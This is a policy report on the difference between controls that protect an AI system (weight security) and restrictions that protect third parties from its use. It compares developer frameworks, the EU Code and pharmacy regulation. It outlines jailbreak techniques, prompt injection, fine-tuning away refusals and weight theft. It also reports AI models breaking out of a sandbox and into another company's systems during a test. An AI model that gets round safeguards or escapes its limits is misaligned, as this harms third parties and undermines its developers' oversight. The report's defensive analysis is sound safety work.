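# Controls that protect an AI system and controls that protect other people from its use

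## What a control protects, and from whom

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems use the word *safeguard* for two kinds of control. A *system-protecting control*, such as encryption of the model weights, keeps people from stealing, altering, leaking or disabling the system. The system includes its accounts, its data, the computers it runs on and its *model weights*, the trained numbers that make up a model. A *use restriction* limits what people with legitimate access can do with the system, so that they do not harm others. For example, a company may train a chatbot to refuse requests for help with a poison.

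Controls that protect an AI system need different evidence from controls that protect other people from its use. An audit can establish that nobody has copied the model's weights without showing whether a paying customer can get a poison recipe from it. Developers' frameworks, technical standards and government contracts often put both kinds of control under one heading, which makes it easy to mistake proof of one for proof of the other. That mistake is worst for *third parties*, people who don't build, buy or operate the system but can be harmed by its use. *Misuse* here means harmful use of a working system by someone who has access to it.

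### The cabinet and the counter

An American pharmacy works under both sorts of control. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Physical security controls for practitioners* requires it to keep controlled substances, including opioid painkillers, in a "securely locked, substantially constructed cabinet". It may instead scatter most of them among the ordinary stock, where a thief will have trouble finding them. Under the Code's *Purpose of issue of prescription*, a prescription for such a drug is valid only if a practitioner issues it for a legitimate medical purpose in the usual course of professional practice, and the pharmacist who fills it has a "corresponding responsibility" for ensuring that it meets these conditions.

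A pharmacy's locked cabinet protects the stock from people who aren't authorized to handle it. The prescription rule protects the public from what paying customers could do with the drugs. The lock also supports the rule, because anyone could take pills from an open shelf without a prescription, but a better lock doesn't stop the pharmacy from filling a bad prescription.

A control can protect drugs from theft without protecting people from the way a pharmacy dispenses them. The Justice Department's *Walgreens Agrees to Pay Up to $350 Million*, a press release of April 2025, describes a case against one of the largest US pharmacy chains. The government alleged that from about August 2012 to March 2023 Walgreens knowingly filled millions of unlawful prescriptions, some for excessive quantities of opioids and some well before the patient could have needed more. The company allegedly pressed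 its pharmacists to fill prescriptions too quickly to check them, withheld its own data on suspect prescribers and stopped pharmacists from warning one another. Walgreens settled for $300 million, plus $50 million if it is sold or merged before fiscal year 2032. These remained allegations, and no court determined liability. In the government's account, the pharmacies dispensed the drugs themselves, so an inspector who checked only the locks on the drug cabinets could have passed every store.

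Like "safeguard", the word "diversion" in pharmacy regulation is used in connection with both kinds of control. The cabinet rule is about obstructing "theft or diversion", and a US attorney in the Walgreens case used "diversion" for what happened at the till.

### Four questions to ask of any control

1. What or whom does it protect?
2. Against whom: an outsider, an insider, an authorised user, or the model itself?
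3. Who bears the loss if it fails?
4. Who can switch it off?

The cabinet protects against burglars and dishonest staff, and the prescription rule against customers and sometimes doctors. An AI control may also have to protect against the model itself. This has no counterpart in a pharmacy, because pills cannot act. Some AI models work as *agents*, which take actions on a computer as well as answering questions, and an agent might copy itself to a machine outside its developer's control. *For Policy's Sake*, a forum post by a lawyer who works on AI governance, includes preventing this among the tasks of AI security.

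Who bears the loss when a control fails indicates who will maintain it unprompted. A pharmacy has its own reasons to buy a good lock because it loses stock in a burglary, but it earns money from filling a bad prescription that harms someone else. Similarly, an operator has its own reasons to protect its system, but restricting use may reduce its sales, so outsiders have more reason to ask for proof of those restrictions. Failures of system protection can also harm outsiders, however. Netkachova and Bloomfield's *Security Informed Safety* describes the December 2015 attack on power distributors in Ukraine, in which intruders disconnected 30 substations and 80,000 customers lost electricity. Most of those customers had no say in how the companies ran their networks. The third question therefore helps identify incentives, but classifying a control also requires the first.

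The fourth question helps identify controls that exist but do nothing. Walgreens could not repeal the prescription rule, but if the allegations are right, its managers could deny pharmacists the time and information needed to check prescriptions, with much the same effect. With an AI system, the people who can disable or weaken a control may be the developer's engineers, a business customer who has negotiated an exemption or, for refusals, anyone who holds a copy of the weights.

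### Why a secure system can still do harm

Information security, the profession behind most system-protecting controls, has three aims. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for federal information security describe the work as protecting information and information systems from unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction, in order to provide these three things:

- *Confidentiality*: only people with permission can see the information.
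- *Integrity*: nobody improperly changes or destroys it.
- *Availability*: people who are entitled to it can reach it promptly and reliably.

For an AI model, this means roughly that the weights and the customers' data stay secret, that nobody tampers with them, and that the service is available when customers need it.

Suppose a man opens an account in his own name, pays for it, and has a chatbot write letters that trick pensioners out of their savings. The weights have not leaked, nobody has altered them, and the service the fraud depends on has run all day. All three aims are met even though the pensioners have lost their money, because the aims cover only the condition of the system and its information.

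The legal definition covers unauthorized *use*, but it ties protection against such use to the same three aims. A fraudulent use that damages none of them therefore has no clear place in the definition, even if it is unauthorized under the developer's *usage policy* (contract terms that forbid certain uses, whether or not anything technical enforces them). The same section defines an "incident" more broadly, as either a threat to integrity, confidentiality or availability, or a violation of law, security policies, security procedures or "acceptable use policies". A federal employee who wrote the letters on an agency's chatbot would therefore cause a security incident even if the agency's information stayed secure.

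*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attackers' aims into breaches of availability, integrity and privacy. For generative AI, which produces text or images, it adds "misuse enablement", which means getting round the technical restrictions that an owner has placed on a system's use, such as those meant to prevent output that could harm others. This category is narrower than misuse, because it excludes the fraudster who gets his letters just by asking, without getting round any restriction.

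### Safety and security

Much of the confusion about safeguards comes from two older words, and writers have drawn the border between them in at least three places.

One way to distinguish safety from security is by intent. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) assigns accidents to safety and attacks to security, and uses a message from Alice to Bob to show why the two need different tools. If noise might garble the message, Alice adds a checksum, a short number computed from the text, and Bob computes it again to see whether it still matches. The checksum is useless against Eve, who rewrites the message on purpose, because she can compute a new one for her version. To detect her changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

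That works well for messages but less well for misuse, which Lin and colleagues place on both sides. They count it as misuse in the safety sense when a user relies on a chatbot's wrong medical advice, and as misuse in the security sense when an attacker tricks a chatbot past its filters to get malicious code. The man with the letters fits neither of their definitions well. He intends harm, so this is not an accident, but he doesn't attack anything, and they define security as resilience against attacks on a system's "data, algorithms, or operations". Their survey of applications nonetheless puts the intentional misuse of chatbots under security and the avoidance of "inherently harmful instructions" under safety. They also count moderation filters as safety mechanisms and defences against people who try to break through the filters as security mechanisms, so a single use restriction is split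 between the two fields.

An older engineering formula, as stated by Netkachova and Bloomfield, classifies controls by what they protect: safety protects the environment from the system, and security protects the system from the environment. By this formula, preventing the fraudster from using the chatbot to harm pensioners is safety work, whatever he intended. A *jailbreak*, a prompt written to get a model past its restrictions, is harder to classify because the attack targets the model but the harm falls on other people. *For Policy's Sake* uses nearly the same formula (safety protects humans from AI, security protects AI from malicious humans) and lists jailbreak prevention under security. It helps to ask what the restriction was meant to protect, since few people jailbreak a chatbot in order to harm it.

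In practice, the border between safety and security often follows the professions. Safety engineers and security engineers developed separate regulations, standards and habits, and the meanings of the two words vary between industries. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) compared definitions from power grids, nuclear plants and telecommunications and found inconsistencies and overlaps. AI has inherited the problem. *Security-First AI* (Tallam, 2025), written from a security company, assigns the protection of data, models and pipelines to security, and accountability and ethical use to safety, which would probably send the fraudster to the safety team. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, assigns "adversarial threats and misuse" to security and harmful content to safety, so the security team would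 handle the fraudster and the safety team would handle his letters.

Tallam also argues that security must come first because every other protection depends on it. This is right in that a model that an intruder has altered may no longer refuse what its developer trained it to refuse. That is a reason to secure a system early, but it doesn't show that a secure system will refuse anyone's requests.

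What a control protects is a better guide to judging it than a user's intent or the profession of the people who run it. Intent varies between users while the control stays the same, and a company can move a classifier from its safety team to its security team without changing what the classifier blocks.

### Twelve controls

Naming the event that would count as the control's failure is a quick way to apply the first two questions. A control protects the system if it fails when somebody gets in or gets something out, and it restricts use if it fails when a customer gets help with harming someone. Some controls can fail in both ways and need two sets of evidence.

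| Control | What or whom it protects | Against whom | Kind, and what decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption of model weights | The weights | Outsiders, insiders | System-protecting |
| Multi-factor login (a password plus a second proof) | Accounts | Outsiders with a stolen password | System-protecting |
| Data segregation (keeping each customer's data apart) | Customers' data | Other customers, insiders | System-protecting |
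| Refusal training (teaching a model to turn down harmful requests) | Third parties, sometimes the user | Authorised users | Use restriction |
| Classifiers (separate models that read requests or answers and flag or block harmful ones) | Third parties, sometimes the user | Authorised users | Use restriction |
| Usage policy | Third parties | Authorised users | Use restriction, on paper only until something enforces it |
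| Screening of fine-tuning (extra training that customers give a model through the developer's service) | Third parties | Authorised users who would train the refusals away | Use restriction |
| Identity checks | Accounts; third parties | Impostors; unsuitable customers | Both. Confirming that a person owns an account protects the system; deciding whether that person should have a dangerous ability restricts use |
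| Logging | The system; third parties | Anyone whose actions leave a record | Both. It depends on whether reviewers search the logs for break-ins or for harmful requests |
| Rate limits (caps on the number of requests) | The service and the model; third parties | People who flood the service or copy the model through its answers; users who do harm in bulk | Both. It depends on whether the cap follows from the threat to the service or from the harm that a given volume can do |
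| Prompt-injection defences (against hostile instructions in a model's input) | Users' data and tools; third parties | Outsiders; authorised users | Both. It depends on who writes the hostile text |
| Sandbox (a closed environment for an agent) | The operator's own network; third parties | The model itself | Both. It depends on whose computers lie outside the wall |

Prompt injection needs the most care. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on through the same channel, so an attacker can hide commands in the material. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish *direct* injection, where the attacker is the system's main user and wants to override the developer's instructions, from *indirect* injection, where the attacker plants text in a web page or document that the model later reads on an innocent user's behalf. Resisting planted text mostly protects that user's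 data and tools. Resisting the user's own override upholds whatever restrictions the developer has set. A vendor who publishes a success rate for planted text has told its customers little about jailbreaks. (When Vassilev and colleagues write of a "third party" stealing a user's information by indirect injection, they mean the attacker, who is nearly the reverse of the third party defined above.)

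### Evidence that a use restriction works

Evidence about a use restriction falls into five levels of strength. A security certificate or a clean encryption audit provides no such evidence.

The weakest control is a written rule, such as a usage policy or a public commitment. It defines what the developer forbids and gives grounds for closing an account. Walgreens was subject to a written federal rule throughout the period covered by the complaint.

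Proof that the restriction is switched on is better. For a classifier, this would be a record of which requests pass through it and which customers have exemptions. The proof should show that the restriction is being applied, because a system can be in place and go unused. US states set up prescription drug monitoring programs, databases of patients' opioid prescriptions that doctors and pharmacists can consult to spot people who may be misusing the drugs or selling them on. *Do Drug Monitoring Programs Reduce the Misuse of Opioids?*, a research summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, points out that setting up a database does not ensure that anyone uses it. Only a small share of providers did, so the checks mostly did not happen even though the databases were running.

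The next measure is the model's refusal rate on a fixed list of harmful requests. Anyone can repeat the test and use it to compare models, but a determined user does not keep to the list. Vassilev and colleagues catalogue methods that a list of plainly worded requests would miss, including role-play, encoded text, translation into a less common language, and a series of innocent-looking questions that leads up to the harmful one. Several of these work because the request falls outside the examples in the model's refusal training, but the model can still understand it.

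Repeated attempts also make a user more likely to get past a model's refusals. If each rewording of a harmful request has an independent 1% chance of getting through, a user who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent. The true figure could be much lower, because some requests may never get through, or much higher, because a skilled user learns from each refusal.

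This is why the effort that skilled testers need is stronger evidence. Developers obtain it by *red teaming*, paid or invited attempts to defeat a safeguard. Safe makers have long used a similar measure. In the 2002 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Physical security controls for non-practitioners*, which covers businesses that hold raw and bulk drugs, requires a safe or steel cabinet that withstands 30 man-minutes of surreptitious entry, 10 man-minutes of forced entry and 20 man-hours of lock manipulation. Hours of expert work are a sensible unit for use restrictions too, provided that the report includes who the testers were and what access they had. But this measure makes software safeguards look stronger than they are, because one person can find a jailbreak in a week and post it for others to paste in a minute, whereas a burglar must open each safe afresh. Some attacks also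 work across many requests, and some carry over from one model to another.

The strongest evidence that a control protects other people is a measured change in what harmful users achieve. For AI, this means comparing people who face the restriction with people who do not, and both with people who have no AI system. *Uplift* is how much more someone achieves with the system than with the means they would otherwise have. Such measurements are hard to make, but research on prescription drugs offers a model. *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare* (Buchmueller and Carey, 2017) found no effect on misuse among people with Medicare drug coverage where states merely ran a prescription database. Where states required providers to consult it, measures of misuse fell significantly, and the effect was stronger where the duty applied broadly than where it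 applied only to patients who aroused suspicion. However, Medicare's records do not show pills that people buy on the street, and one chatbot's refusal rate similarly does not show what users then get from another.

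## How AI developers' frameworks separate securing a model from limiting its use

Most companies that build the most capable AI models have published a framework setting out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do when a model acquires them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have adopted one. In these frameworks, *security mitigations* are measures against theft of a model or tampering with it, and *deployment mitigations* are measures that limit harmful use of a released model. Developers distinguish protecting a system from restricting its use more clearly here than almost anywhere else. They differ in how many of their commitments of each kind an outsider could check.

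### Google's framework, step by step

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) governs the models of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Google counts any harm people do with a model's dangerous abilities as misuse, whether it deployed the model or someone stole it. This is broader than the definition given earlier in this report, which covers only people who had legitimate access.

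The process starts with *critical capability levels*, each of which is the smallest set of abilities a model would need to play its part in some route to severe harm. Google has set them for three kinds of misuse: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. A model reaches the weapons level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough extra help, compared with a world without generative AI, to cause severe additional expected harm. In April 2026 Google added a lower *tracked capability level* for weapons, which covers attacks that would be significant but not severe. Staff test a new frontier model against these levels before its first release outside the company. They also set alert thresholds that the model should cross before it reaches a critical level.

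A model that reaches a critical level needs both kinds of mitigation. For security, Google borrows a scale from RAND, an American research institute that in 2024 described five security levels for model weights. RAND defines each level by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably keep out:

- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professional hackers looking for easy targets
- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders
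- SL4: the routine operations of the most capable state hacking units
- SL5: those units' top-priority operations

Google's "level 2+" starts from SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-funded non-state groups. These include background checks, an insider-threat team, reviews of training data for tampering, and staff who can respond to a break-in at any hour. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, this raised Google's previous standard for misuse.

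| Ability that triggers the recommendation | Level | Google's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | A leak could do great damage, but the people whom the model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it |
| Uplift with high-impact cyberattacks | 2+ | States might want the model, but automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage |
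| Manipulation that changes beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high (exploratory) | 2+ | The harm would come more slowly, and society has other defences |
| Substantial acceleration of AI development | 3 | A thief could use the model to build stronger ones, though much of the speed-up would come from the systems around it |
| Full automation of the work of any Google team that improves AI | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon reach abilities far beyond the others in this table |

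The reasoning behind the weapons level assumes that the thief and the eventual user are the same, but a criminal group that stole the weights could sell or publish them to people who could never have broken into Google. Level 2+ partly addresses this by adding protection against well-funded criminals. It does not address the case of a state that steals the weights and fails to keep them to itself.

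For deployment mitigations, Google prescribes a procedure rather than a scale. Staff build a set of safeguards, which may include refusal training, monitoring, account moderation, identity checks and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. They test the set with automated evaluations and red teaming, then assess the *residual risk*, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, in writing. At a critical level they must add a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low in a stated setting. An internal governance body must accept all this before the model goes to outside users, and staff may revise it later after incidents.

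Google also judges the residual risk differently for each kind of control. For security, its engineers run penetration tests, in which hired attackers try to break in, and the model passes if its weights have the recommended level of protection. For deployment, the model passes if the evidence suggests that safeguards have reduced the added likelihood of harm to "an acceptable level". In making that judgment, Google considers how robust the safeguards are, how large the release is, how often people attempt the relevant kind of misuse, and what other companies' public models already offer.

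Google names a security target, but an outside auditor would have to decide what counts as level 2+, because Google aligns itself with the goals and principles of RAND's report rather than its concrete measures. Google may also accept less than the recommended level if its security at least matches what others apply to similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. For deployment, Google requires testing but doesn't specify what result counts as a pass.

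Google's deployment procedure covers misuse only for external releases. Google considers baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, adequate for dealing with misuse by its own staff. An employee who can use a model without its classifiers is therefore restrained mainly by controls on who gets access.

### What Anthropic kept of its two standards

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to have separate standards for securing a model and limiting its use. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* contained an "ASL-3 Security Standard" and an "ASL-3 Deployment Standard", where ASL stands for AI Safety Level. Anthropic explained that a model that crossed a danger threshold could trigger one or the other. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, the company had also committed to pausing development and deployment if it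 could not put adequate protections in place before the next level.

Anthropic restructured its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. The version it still listed as current on December 2 keeps the safety levels only as names for protections already in place. Anthropic found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models, so the policy now sets out what a developer should be able to argue. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, the developer should argue strongly that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights".

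Anthropic's framework addresses misuse and theft of a model in a single argument, but suggests separate measures for each. It suggests restricting the model's behaviour or detecting violations quickly, with a strong case that jailbreaks cannot reliably defeat these safeguards, and taking precautions against opportunistic theft. For novel weapons, the argument should hold even against well-resourced teams, which Anthropic thinks would probably require security of roughly RAND SL4. But SL4 is a recommendation for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to such recommendations on its own.

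Anthropic's commitments on use are easier to test than its commitments on security. It promises to keep classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", the filters it first deployed against requests for help with such weapons. An outsider with access to both sets of classifiers could run the same attacks on each and compare the results. On security, the summary of the same commitment refers only to "a number of noteworthy security controls".

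Anthropic also sets itself dated public goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, one goal was to develop, by January 1, 2027, an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. The company recorded it as complete in October 2026. A developer can clearly meet or miss such a goal, but this one measures how well Anthropic attacks its own classifiers, so meeting it does not show whether they withstand attack.

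Outside checks are limited, despite the amount of documentation. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but the review does not cover substantive outcomes. Anthropic must get an external review of a published risk assessment only if the assessment both covers models that can automate AI research and has significant redactions, or if the trust that helps oversee the company requests a review.

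### OpenAI's three lists

Of the three frameworks, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) separates the two kinds of control most clearly. An appendix lists security controls separately from safeguards against malicious users and safeguards against a *misaligned* model (one that acts against its developers' intentions).

OpenAI requires its list of security controls for any model that reaches "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. It says these will include multi-factor login, access limited to what each job needs, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, round-the-clock monitoring and regular outside audits. An auditor can check most of these controls by direct inspection.

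The list for malicious users is illustrative, and OpenAI warns against reading it as a checklist. It is organized around claims the company might make about a particular release: that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring would catch them before the harm grew too large, or that the people with access can be trusted. Each claim comes with possible measurements, such as how much a red team achieves with given resources, how reliably monitors detect abuse, and how long staff take to patch a known jailbreak. These are good measurements, but the framework doesn't set a score that a model has to reach. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought the directions were fine but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

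OpenAI's thresholds also show that a developer can require one kind of control without the other. A model at High capability in biology needs the security controls, and safeguards against misuse before external release. A model at High capability in cybersecurity needs both, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. A model at High capability in self-improvement needs only the security controls.

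Like Google, OpenAI may take other companies' models into account. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI can lower its own safeguards on the ground that the risk already exists. That reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every company followed it, safeguards across the industry would drift towards those of the least protective company. To lower its safeguards, OpenAI must therefore judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the competitor. Google lists the competitor's model as a factor but does not require itself to stay more protective.

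The level above High is "Critical", for which OpenAI had not yet written a standard in 2025. For a model at that level, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on September 1 that it was. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. By then OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks, after other OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. It held back some larger runs for longer and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls.

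OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. It required them to "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or from attacking hardened targets from start to finish. As evidence, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, and because classifiers and monitoring add protection beyond the model's own refusals, the 8.5% of requests it didn't refuse is not the rate at which attackers would beat the whole system. But OpenAI gave no passing score for the test, so a reader cannot tell whether 85% would have stopped the release. The company had already said in August that it was rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

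*Path to Astra* names malicious users and the model's own unauthorised actions as two routes to severe cyber harm, but not theft of the weights.

### Two routes to the same harm

Preventing theft matters because someone who steals a model's weights can get around nearly all the controls on its use. Classifiers run on the developer's computers and are not part of the weights, so the thief's copy runs without them. Refusal training is built into the weights, but someone who holds them can usually remove it with a modest amount of further training. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) gives this as the reason for security mitigations: "access to model weights allows removal of most safeguards".

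The first version of OpenAI's framework, a 2023 beta, made the same point a rule. OpenAI would decide whether to deploy a model based on its risk score after mitigation, but would set the model's security based on its score before mitigation. This makes sense because a thief gets the model without most of its mitigations.

A small formula shows how the two kinds of control work together. Let *p* be the probability that someone steals the weights, *U* the harm to expect if an unrestricted copy is loose, and *S* the harm to expect from the restricted service if no theft occurs. Then

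expected harm = *pU* + (1 − *p*)*S*

Take *p* = 0.05, *U* = 10 and *S* = 1, in any unit of harm. These numbers are only illustrations. Theft contributes 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 and the service contributes 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, for a total of 1.45. Now suppose the developer can afford either to halve the chance of theft or to halve the harm from the service:

- Halving *p* gives 0.025 × 10 + 0.975 × 1 = 1.225.
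- Halving *S* gives 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.975.

Here, improving use restrictions reduces the total more than improving security does. But if use restrictions improve until *S* is 0.1, the total falls to 0.595, and theft accounts for 0.5 of that, or about 84%. Halving *S* again would then reduce the total by less than 0.05, while halving *p* would reduce it by almost 0.25, so a developer that has already limited misuse this well should turn to security.

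Halving *p* saves *p*(*U* − *S*)/2, and halving *S* saves (1 − *p*)*S*/2. These savings are equal when *S* = *pU*, which is 0.5 in this example. The restricted service is the larger problem when *S* is above that value, and theft is the larger problem when *S* is below it.

Anthropic made a qualitative judgment of this sort in May 2025, when it removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 Security Standard had to stop. It explained in its changelog that the relevant weapons threat involves large numbers of people with access to an unguarded model, and that a *universal jailbreak*, a single prompt technique that works on nearly every request, is more likely than theft to give them that access. In the formula's terms, Anthropic thought that *S* was still well above *pU*. The argument is reasonable, but every improvement in the classifiers weakens the case for leaving insiders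 out.

The formula assumes that theft either happens or doesn't in a given period, and that *U* covers all the harm that follows if it does. It gives every thief the same *U*, although a government that keeps a stolen model secret and a gang that posts it online would do very different damage. It also treats the three quantities as independent, but strict limits on the service might make theft more attractive, and a control such as logging may lower both *p* and *S*. It has no separate term for harm that the model does on its own initiative. If a rival's equally capable model is freely available, *U* and *S* should count only the harm that this model adds. The hardest problem is that nobody has good estimates of *p* or *U*. The formula is useful for seeing which conclusion an argument supports, but it cannot show that a total is low enough.

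### Open weights

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, which corresponds to *p* = 1 in the formula. The second term is then zero, and the expected harm is *U*. The weights can no longer be stolen because they are already public. Restrictions on the developer's own service do not change the total, because anyone they would have stopped can run a copy without them.

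Developers can then protect third parties only by lowering *U* itself, before release. One way is to test what the model can do once someone has removed its refusals. Under OpenAI's framework, if the weights will be public, testers should match the access that attackers will have, for example by fine-tuning the model. OpenAI should also reassess an existing model when releasing its weights if the earlier assessment no longer fits.

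The other way is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model. Developers can filter their training data so that the model never reads, for example, the technical literature most useful for making a pathogen more dangerous. Research in 2025 and 2026 gave this approach some support. Models trained on filtered data knew much less about the filtered subject and performed nearly as well on others. They were also far more resistant to attempts to train the knowledge back in than models that had only learned to refuse. Some of the later work found that filtering was more effective in larger models.

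A filtered model can often still use the missing information if a user pastes it into the prompt or connects the model to a search tool, and someone with enough data and computing power can teach the model the subject. Filtering also probably works better for narrow factual knowledge than for a skill like hacking, which overlaps with ordinary programming. A developer would have to measure how much filtering reduces *U* for a given model.

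Google's rule that the benefits of open release may outweigh the risks appears among the conditions for adequate security, as a reason to accept weaker protection of the weights. The rule affects how the model can be used at least as much as its security, since publishing the weights removes the deployment mitigations that depend on Google's servers.

### What California and New York require

GovAI notes that lawmakers have built on these frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. On system protection, the framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer. On use, it must describe how the developer decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance through expert-level help with a biological weapon, and how it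 applies mitigations and judges whether they are adequate. The law sets no minimum standard for either kind of control. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or bodily injury. New York's RAISE Act will follow a similar pattern from January 1, 2027. The trade news site The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Both laws make it risky for developers to break their own commitments but let them decide how demanding those commitments are. OpenAI has written a separate document to show how it meets California's law and the EU's code of practice.

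### Where the frameworks blur the two

The meaning of "security" has begun to change. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, security controls protect the company's models and systems from attackers, and sandboxes belong to the safeguards against a misaligned model. In its August 2026 post on pacing, OpenAI defines security measures as those that "limit what AI systems can access or affect", which includes sandboxes. The change is understandable after a model has broken out of a sandbox, and the engineering overlaps, but a statement that OpenAI has strengthened its security could now mean that its weights are harder to steal, that other people's computers are safer from its models, or both.

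The contents list of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* places the security of model weights in the chapter on misalignment, under "blocking interventions", next to sandboxes and reviews of code changes. Weight security partly belongs there because a model might try to copy itself out, which Google notes its security mitigations also guard against. But showing that a model cannot take its own weights requires different evidence from showing that a criminal or a spy cannot take them.

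OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, groups controls by stage, with headings for research, internal deployment and external deployment. This suits the staff who do the work, but a reader who wants to know which controls prevent theft rather than misuse has to sort through them under each heading.

The two kinds of control conflict in one item of OpenAI's 2025 framework. Among the safeguards that could support trust in users, the framework lists access conditions that vary between customers, such as rate limits, permission to fine-tune and "releasing weights". A developer can later tighten a rate limit or withdraw permission to fine-tune. Once a customer has the weights, the developer has only the contract to rely on, and the protection of third parties depends on how well that customer secures its copy.

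Anthropic's joint argument about product misuse and model theft is a milder case. It usefully starts from the harm, which is the same by either route. But unless the developer states the risk from each route separately, extensive evidence on jailbreaks could let the argument pass with little evidence on theft, or the reverse.

A single product can also combine both kinds of control. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Zero retention protects the customer's information, since nobody can steal records that Anthropic has not kept, while monitoring protects other people from the customer. The two also conflict, because investigators who suspect gradual misuse would want to read past conversations that were not kept. A customer's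 auditor can confirm that the records are gone, but measuring how much misuse the monitoring still catches without them would require trials with realistic harmful requests.

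## How the EU Code of Practice and NIST documents divide the two

The European Union asks more of developers than California and New York do. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers one way to comply with part of the EU's AI Act. Its Commitment 5 covers *safety mitigations*, which are mostly use restrictions, and Commitment 6 covers *security mitigations*, which are mostly controls that protect the system.

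The chapter applies to models with *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have such models, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the Code's signatories.

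### Commitments 5 and 6

Commitment 5 requires signatories to make their safety mitigations "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks or *fine-tuning attacks*, in which someone retrains a model to undo its refusals. The Code suggests eight types of mitigation, including cleaning the training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and opening access in stages. Some of these, such as methods for making the model's reasoning visible, concern the model's own behaviour rather than its users', so "safety mitigation" is a wider term than "use restriction".

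Commitment 6 covers theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. Signatories must set a *Security Goal* that specifies which attackers they intend to stop, which must include insiders and non-state outside groups. The Code's glossary describes such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with major attack infrastructure but no initial access to the company. This description closely follows RAND's description of outside attackers at SL3, and it may be why Google added protection against insiders and well-funded non-state groups to its level 2+.

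An appendix to the EU Code of Practice sets out the security measures. Developers must register every device that holds unreleased model weights, encrypt the weights, review who has access to them at least every six months, and run background checks on staff who might get access. They may substitute another measure if it achieves the same objective.

Commitment 5 has no comparable description of the person who misuses a model. An auditor can ask whether ten professionals with €1 million could steal the weights, but can ask whether a classifier would stop a chemistry graduate with three free weeks only if the company's own risk scenarios include such a person.

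Commitment 6 also has two exceptions that Commitment 5 lacks. It doesn't apply to a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of one that anyone can download, and it lapses when the developer publishes the model's weights. The first exception makes sense because stealing a model adds little harm if a better one is free. But the Code doesn't specify whether "inferior" means weaker at everything or weaker overall, and a model that is weaker overall could still be the best available at designing proteins.

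A few controls are listed in categories a reader might not expect. Withholding weights from public download is listed as a safety mitigation. Sandboxes and limits on a model's output rate are listed under security, as ways to prevent exfiltration of the weights.

### What the model report must contain

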